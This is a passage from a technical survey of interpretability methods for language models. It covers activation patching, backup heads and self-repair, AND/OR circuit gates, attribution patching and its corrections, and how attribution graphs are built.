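Unlike the Boolean and absolute-value networks, the five-layer model in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) processes language. It was designed to have interpretable parts and trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their values for any token, so its output is exactly the sum of eight known vectors. GPT-4o mini described what activated a neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

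Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer. They gave each model the correct number of features and of active features. The transcoder was clearly better, with a normalised error of 0.01 against 0.038 for the autoencoder. The mean cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, against 0.465 for the autoencoder. But although the transcoder could have represented this MLP exactly, it reached an error of 1% without fully recovering the MLP's neurons.

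They also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. A typical neuron in this smaller MLP combined the roles of about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One helped predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". Even an exact attribution score for such a neuron would merge all these roles.

Researchers who know a network's neurons still have to find its circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a search found 11 neurons that alone could produce 95% of the full model's probability for "eat". Removing them left 20% of the original probability, so other parts of the network can also produce the answer. Another approach is to train models in which most weights are zero, but *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method used on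 those models finds unfaithful circuits.

### From small networks to large ones

A hand-built network can prove that a transcoder may reconstruct outputs perfectly and still get the mechanism wrong, but it cannot show how often this happens in a large model. Eight features are enough to tabulate 16 inputs, but thirty yes-or-no inputs have over a billion combinations. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be impossible at that scale, which would force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps. However, a transcoder only has to be accurate on its training text, and Olah's experiment gives reason to expect memorised features for passages that recur many times, such as software licences.

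Neither toy network contains attention, so these experiments also don't test computations that move information between tokens. Some encouraging evidence comes from GPT-2, a trained model whose mechanism for comparing numbers researchers had already studied by other means. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire applied cross-layer transcoders to this mechanism and concluded that the transcoders can find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but may break a mechanism down differently from earlier analyses.

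For models without a known mechanism, Lange and colleagues propose blocking the connection between two layers in the original model. If the later layer only reinforces a feature that the earlier layer has already computed, the model should still show the behaviour. If the behaviour breaks down, the later layer was using an intermediate result, and a graph that skips this step is wrong.

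## Experiments that remove or restore parts of trained models

Researchers usually study the mechanisms of trained language models by changing activations and observing the output. The standard experiment is activation patching, which is the same operation as an interchange intervention. Researchers mostly use it early in an investigation, before they have an algorithm in mind, to find out which components matter.

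### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If the aim is to explain why the model answers "Rome" to the first, that prompt is the clean one and the second is the corrupted one. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted run. If "Rome" becomes less likely, that activation was necessary for the answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If "Rome" comes back, that activation was enough to restore the answer.

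The two experiments can give opposite results, so Mueller recommends activating components as well as ablating them. Suppose components A and B feed into C, only C affects the output, and both A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Experiment | C if it computes A AND B | C if it computes A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A or B alone | 1 → 0 | stays 1 |
| Noise both | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
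| Denoise A or B alone | stays 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Denoise both | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Ranking components by the effect of noising each one alone therefore misses those in an OR gate, and ranking them by the effect of denoising each one alone misses those in an AND gate, however precisely we measure the effects. With two components, the Shapley value of each is the average of its noising and denoising effects. This average is ½ for both gates, but reporting the two effects separately distinguishes them.

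Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate another difference between noising and denoising with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean output already contains the result of every earlier step, so restoring it brings back the answer without showing how the model reached it.

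The results of both experiments also depend on the choice of prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any component that makes the answer a country, since that component does the same thing in both runs.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior backward from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared, with help from induction heads and previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from "John", and three name mover heads copy the remaining name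 to the output. On average, the full model's logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. The circuit kept 87% of this difference when the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies of them. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying "Mary" to the output, and Wang and colleagues named the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John".

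A circuit without the backups could reproduce the model's answers and still give a wrong prediction about what happens when the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness. Removing any set of heads K should leave the circuit C and the whole model M performing equally well:

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

Here F is the average logit difference. If a model contains two identical circuits joined by an OR, either one alone reproduces the output. If researchers have found only the first circuit and K is all of it, removing K leaves nothing of their explanation, but the model still works because the second circuit remains.

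The 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, scored well on completeness when the removed set K was random or was a whole group, such as the name movers. A greedy search for the worst cases found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER

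Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combined noising with denoising to find both AND and OR gates. They searched for edges, the connections between components, and classified them by how they combine at the receiving component. They also defined a third kind of gate, the ADDER, which sums separate contributions and is the only one of the three that fits a linear attribution.

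They ran each search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and sorted the edges as follows:

- AND: edges found only by noising
- OR: edges found only by denoising
- ADDER: edges found by both

The two searches need to return about the same number of edges. If the noising search returns many more, the smaller denoising set will lack some ADDER edges, which will then look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues found that misclassification was acceptably low when the sets were the same size, and assumed this throughout.

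They tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and two other tasks. One was to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and the other was to continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". For each task they found circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges using three methods, which handle an OR gate differently when they use only noising:

- ACDC, the greedy search from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backward from the output and deletes each edge whose removal barely matters. It deletes the first edge of an OR because the second is still there, then keeps the second. The order of the search determines which one survives.
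- EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients while all the other edges are in place. Both edges of an OR get a score near zero, so it finds neither.
- EdgePruning trains a mask over all edges, with a limit on how many it can keep. One edge of an OR is enough to preserve the output, and the mask's starting values determine which one it keeps.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer whose two heads each output 1. Its OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the heads' outputs. EAP fails on this function for the same reason that gradient times input does.

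### One edge or two

To test the sorting, the researchers removed one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, repeating this 30 times for each receiving component. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing a single OR edge changed little, and removing two ADDER edges had a clearly larger effect than removing one. For an isolated gate with two inputs, these results would follow from the way the edges were sorted, so the test mainly confirms that the gates behave consistently whether the rest of the network is in its clean or its corrupted state.

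Chen and colleagues also built circuits from the combined noising and denoising effects. Removing one of these circuits damaged the model more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of edges, so the combined circuits were more complete. The gap was largest for EAP.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For each method, the researchers generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits differed. The table shows how much larger this count was on average for noising-only circuits on the indirect-object task.

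| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The other two tasks gave similar results. For EdgePruning on the indirect-object task, the extra variation stayed at about 8% to 10% of the circuit's size. A method that always misses both edges of an OR will give consistent results, so EAP's low figures do not mean that its circuits are more complete.

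### What the gates join

Chen and colleagues compared the gates that ACDC found on the indirect-object task with the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the attention heads. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This suggests that the inputs to an OR gate can substitute for one another, so these gates may be real cases of overdetermination. ADDER gates often involved MLP layers and spanned longer distances, and the final output added the contributions of the three name-mover heads.

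ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output, which is encouraging for linear attribution. But the study does not establish how common each gate is in GPT-2, because the proportions depend on the discovery method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also found few AND edges. One reason is that EdgePruning assesses edges individually, so each edge in a gate is credited with only part of the gate's effect.

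The combined circuits generally reproduced the model's outputs about as well as the noising-only ones, except with EAP, where the noising-only circuits were much worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the similar results make it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Someone who only wants a small circuit that gives the right answers can leave out the spare edges, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to include them, because the model may still perform the behaviour through them.

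### The Hydra effect

Compensation also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the most likely token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit. Direct effects form a linear attribution because they sum to the logit when the final normalisation is held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

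For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the top token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

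McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways a component can have a direct effect on the output but no total effect. Let y = x + f, where x normally has the value u. With erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. With self-repair, f is 0 while x is present and u when x is missing, so y is always u. In both cases, the direct effect of x is u and its total effect is 0. But when x is present, it produces the whole output in the self-repair case, whereas f cancels its contribution in the erasure case.

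Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to keep backups because of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

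In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in models from several families, using samples of general training text as input. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

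Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair.

One source of this repair is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shrinks the stream, and dividing by the smaller value scales up what remains. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation accounted for roughly 30% of the repair on average, although they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

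The other is what they call anti-erasure, in which some later neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution cancel less of it once the head is gone. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for more than 16% of the tokens tested.

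Partial repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring contributions. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when repair hides much of the effect of removing them. Components near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit may still be misclassified.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found signs that attention heads compensate for one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers suppressed features for the name of an aunt or uncle on "Sally" in the prompt, but only in the calculation that determines where heads attend. They had to do this in about 3% to 10% of the heads before the model predicted other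 common names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one starts, but they have not studied this in detail. Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed cannot represent this response.

### Part of the mechanism or an artefact

An ablation can create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this, as the normalisation effect appears to be. They recommend avoiding zero ablation in particular. In one head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the normalisation divisor on all of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while substituting activations from other text shrank it on 91% of them.

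A more speculative explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the answer represented in the residual stream. If no early head copies the name, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head responds to it. The backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, and also in this task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, compensation is a by-product of normal computation. However, induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis may apply to only some functions.

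Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that compensation comes from normal computation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the indirect-object circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Their method measures each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A known backup ranked above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score they computed from the intact model. They prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component, in which case no score based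 on these measurements could distinguish them. The change in the backup's effect after the removal is the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to the removed heads.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether any comparable damage would activate the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in their effect on the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets revealed the backups no better than chance. Holding the normalisation fixed made the backups easier to identify, so rescaling does not explain the result. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the identified heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, so changes in those heads had been compensating for much of the damage.

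Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. When they amplified or reduced a layer's output, the reversal grew or shrank roughly in proportion. A layer's direct contribution can therefore include material that the next layer removes. When they deleted a layer's output, some of the next layers added part of it back, but the researchers caution that deletion puts the model in an unnatural state and that a different mechanism may be responsible. GPT-2 did not show the reversal, so the reversal cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

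Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already present before an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Using matched pairs of true and false statements, they moved these neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). Within this range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

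contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 later components tested, and was negative for 52 of those. A negative slope means that the component supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the original signal weakens. Lines fitted at three points also predicted the contributions halfway between those points fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

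A dormant backup can follow the same rule. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when λ is 0. Its score in the intact model would be zero despite its negative slope. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The rule does not extend to more extreme interventions, where the response levels off. The study also does not show how common negative slopes are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the four larger models for their links to words about truth and falsehood.

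## Comparisons of estimated contributions with measured effects

Patching and ablation need a separate run of the model for every component, which soon takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024) that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these interventions from gradients, with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Its scores are linear attributions that predict the results of the interventions, so researchers can check them by running some of the interventions.

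### A slope in place of an experiment

Let a be a component's activation in the clean run, a + δ its activation in the corrupted run, and M the output measure, such as the difference between two logits. Patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion writes this change in terms of the slope of M at a, its curvature at a, and further terms:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Apart from the sign, that term equals gradient times input with the corrupted activation as the baseline.

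Attribution patching's estimate can be far off when attention is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's attention score is higher than the second's by s. The softmax function, which converts scores into attention weights, then gives the first token a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the clean run s is 6 and the weight is 0.998. In the corrupted run s is 0 and the weight is 0.5, so patching lowers the weight by 0.498. But the slope of the softmax at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.015. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25 and the predicted rise is 1.5, which is about three times the true rise and more than an attention weight can change.

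Other ways to estimate the same drop from derivatives give very different answers:

| Method | Drop in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Actual change | 0.498 |
| Slope at the start (attribution patching) | 0.015 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | 0.059 |
| Slope halfway between the two values | 0.271 |
| Slope and curvature at five points along the way | 0.488 |

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also found that midpoint slopes came closer to measured patching effects than slopes at the start, at least at the readout position.

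### Corrections for saturation, cancellation and curvature

Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation by calculating the attention step exactly. When they patch a query or a key (the two vectors whose dot product gives an attention score), they recompute the attention weights and use the gradient only to estimate how the change in those weights affects the output. In the example, this gives the drop of 0.498 exactly. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

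Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.01. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values. Blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, so the component no longer looks unimportant. The method with both corrections is called AtP*.

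"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" (2024) tested attribution patching and a modified version, AtP*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives, and AtP* missed fewer of them. Both did somewhat worse when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated texts.

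In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore calculate the term ½ δᵀHδ for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass per component. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps, as in the last row of the table above.

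They compared this with integrated gradients along the line from the component's clean activation to its corrupted one. The next table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of measured effects, for the five components with the largest measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
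| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

In Pythia-410M, the activations change so much that a one-step correction overshoots. On factual recall, large errors remain even with several steps. In theory, both multi-step methods approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows, so curvature alone does not seem to explain these errors.

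Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. Head L4H11 of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction raises it to 12th.

### Methods that agree with one another

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether feature rankings are right when several attribution methods give similar ones. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and trained two probes to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One was a linear classifier on all the features. The other was a network with 32 hidden neurons, which used only the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and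 were active in at least 5% of sentences.

They scored each feature's contribution to the probes' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. They then intervened on the features in GPT-2 itself, by setting a feature to zero or adding to it (steering), and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The main comparison used steering at the last token for all 116 features. Because they ran many tests, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

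For the nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input, and the 0.20 correlation was not significant after the correction. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects. When the researchers instead drew 20 features at a time with ten random seeds, no correlation remained significant after the correction.

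However, the attribution formulas only partly explain this mismatch. The scores describe a probe, while the interventions change GPT-2, which may use the same features differently or not at all. All three methods give identical and exact scores for the linear probe, yet these scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects in GPT-2 and at −0.05 with their direction.

Another, simpler explanation for the failure on direction is that the sign of the linear probe's average score for a feature is largely due to chance. Averaged over sentences, this score is the feature's weight times the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in 100 background sentences, and both samples come from the same dataset. The probe's weights alone correlated with direction at 0.41. Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging, but they predicted the direction of ablation effects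 only slightly better than chance, with correlations of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one among active features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. After they added a clause with a sentiment word, SHAP scores separated the changed features from randomly chosen ones fairly well (AUROC 0.79, where 0.5 is chance). After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

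### Strong paths that cancel

A component can have a score near zero because it does very little, or because it has large effects that cancel. To tell these cases apart, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide integrated gradients among all the paths from input to output. For a path from input x through neurons h₁ and h₂ to output y, with baseline b, the contribution is

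C = (x − b) × ∫₀¹ (∂h₁/∂x) × (∂h₂/∂h₁) × (∂y/∂h₂) dα

where α has the same role as in integrated gradients. Longer paths have more factors. By the chain rule, the slope of the output is the sum of such products over all paths, so the contributions obey the sum rule. The paths that start at one input add up to its integrated gradients score, and those through one neuron add up to its conductance.

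Their toy network computes d = a + b − ab, the formula for OR. Each input feeds the output d directly and also feeds a neuron c, which computes the product that d subtracts. With a zero baseline, the four paths have these contributions:

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Contribution at a = −1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | a | −1 |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 1 |
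| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 1 |
| b → d | b | b | 2 |

When a is −1 and b is 2, the output is 3. Setting a to 0 lowers the output to 2, but the integrated gradients score for a is 0 because the two paths from a cancel. The slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which goes from 1 to −1 along the line from the baseline and averages zero.

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a network trained on MNIST digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One first-layer neuron is strongly active on images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the logit for 3. The network has 16,384 paths from this neuron to that logit, and their positive and negative contributions are both large but almost cancel. These contributions are about as large as those to the logits for 8 and 9, where the neuron has a strong net effect. Other neurons have small scores because all their paths are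 weak.

The amount of cancellation depends partly on how finely a score is divided, since splitting it into smaller positive and negative parts can only increase their gross total. Patching gives better evidence that the cancelling effects are real. When Liu and colleagues set all the neuron's positive paths to their baseline values, the output changed by about the sum of those paths' scores, and likewise for the negative paths. Blocking only the negative paths would therefore have a large effect, even though the neuron's score is close to zero.

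They also studied a model of the mouse retina with two hidden layers of 16 channels, each representing a cell type, so each output cell has 16 × 16 = 256 paths. For the cell they examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and became active just as the excitatory paths peaked. This suggests that inhibition shapes each burst of firing instead of suppressing the cell continuously. Scores for whole channels do not show where excitation and inhibition meet. These findings are about the model, whose predictions for this cell correlated at 0.57 with the recorded firing rate.

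Path scores are sums of gradients, so they have some of the same limits. In the toy network, they still split the joint effect −ab equally between the inputs. Language models also have too many neurons for the current algorithm. The algorithm found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes, but storing the slopes between two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

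### A linear graph that predicts knockouts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found much better agreement between linear scores and interventions. They treat both attention heads and MLPs as selecting from a set of stored or incoming values, and keep these selections fixed as they were in the forward pass. This turns the transformer into a linear graph, which they can read without gradients. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching the whole state, so fixing them may lose little on some tasks.

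They score an earlier component's influence on a later attention head by how much its output spreads out the attention scores of different tokens. For a later MLP, they use the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs. They then sum each component's influence over all later heads, and separately over all later MLPs.

They tested these totals on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each test, they subtracted one component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation between the totals and the drop in performance was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

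The result is encouraging, but the test is easier than predicting what a component does on a particular prompt. The scores are totals over 1,000 sentences, and the researchers chose five components per layer to cover the full range of scores, which makes the components easier to rank. The scores also measure only the size of an influence, not its sign, so opposing influences do not cancel as they do in ordinary attributions.

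The same graph can trace which components contributed to a single answer, but these contributions did not match causal effects. First-layer components were credited with large contributions on every prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared indirect-object prompts with versions in which no name was repeated. Heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the second set, while the frequency of first-layer components hardly changed. Without this comparison, the first-layer components would have looked as important to the task as the circuit.

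### Scores learned from interventions

Gradient descent can also adjust the scores until they work well in interventions. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start with equal scores for all components and repeat four steps:

1. Choose at random how many components to keep, k.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher weights for higher scores.
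3. Run the model with each component's output mixed, according to its weight, with its output on a contrasting prompt.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model is more likely to keep its original answer.

Because k keeps changing, training produces a single ranking in which every smaller circuit is part of the larger ones.

The method ranked first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with 5.6 points against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how much of the model's logit difference a circuit keeps, averaged across circuit sizes. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose the answer, so a high score does not mean it closely reproduces the model. Arora and colleagues also measured how often small circuits still favor the right answer. On this measure, integrated gradients did slightly better than the learned scores for some types of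 component.

Learned scores are closely related to gradient-based attributions. Arora and colleagues prove that, after centring the scores, the first gradient of their training objective is equivalent to gradient times input, and one step of simple gradient descent gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can improve on these estimates because it adjusts each score while other components are partly replaced. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned ranking mostly about MLP layers, and much less about attention heads. However, the learned scores do not add up to the output, and they rank components for a whole task, not for one prompt.

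### When a linear estimate is accurate enough

The Taylor expansion suggests a simple test of attribution patching, which compares the first omitted term with the estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · ∇M(a)|)

Zhang and Wang consider the estimate accurate when this ratio is well below 1. The error can be as large as the estimate when the ratio is near 1. The ratio is about 3 in the saturated attention example. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large.

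Linear estimates work best when the activation changes little and the rest of the network responds to it almost linearly. For MLP neurons, patching the value after the activation function helps. Zhang and Wang's correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for these values, compared with 56% to 67% for values before the function, where there was more curvature to correct. Whole layers may be harder to estimate than single heads or neurons because patching them makes a larger change.

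The accuracy of attribution patching can vary widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with measured effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. For one kind of instruction change in π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

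The errors are often systematic enough to correct with a few measurements. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. A component's error also tended to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over prompts did not remove it. Correcting the estimates for some prompts with errors measured on others reduced the error in the components' average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

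Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then actually patching the components with the highest scores. This exposes components whose scores are too high, but not important ones that the filter missed. They patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a limit on how large a missed effect could be. The limit applies to components patched one at a time, so it does not rule out a group of backup components that matters only when several are missing.

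## Attribution graphs of production language models

Attribution patching assumes that a network responds linearly to an intervention, which is only roughly true. To build an attribution graph, researchers replace or freeze the network's nonlinear parts so that the contributions between features add up exactly on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues published this form of the method in March 2025 and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

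### Making a model linear for one prompt

The construction has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Its weights stay the same for every prompt.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns. From then on, each head moves information between the same positions in the same proportions, whatever happens to the features.
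3. Record the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream, and always divide by that number.
4. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's real output and add the difference back as a constant. With these error terms, the substitute reproduces all the original activations and logits.
5. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens, and calculate an edge for each direct contribution.

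*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the substitute model matches the original only on the prompt it was built for, because its error terms are specific to that prompt.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

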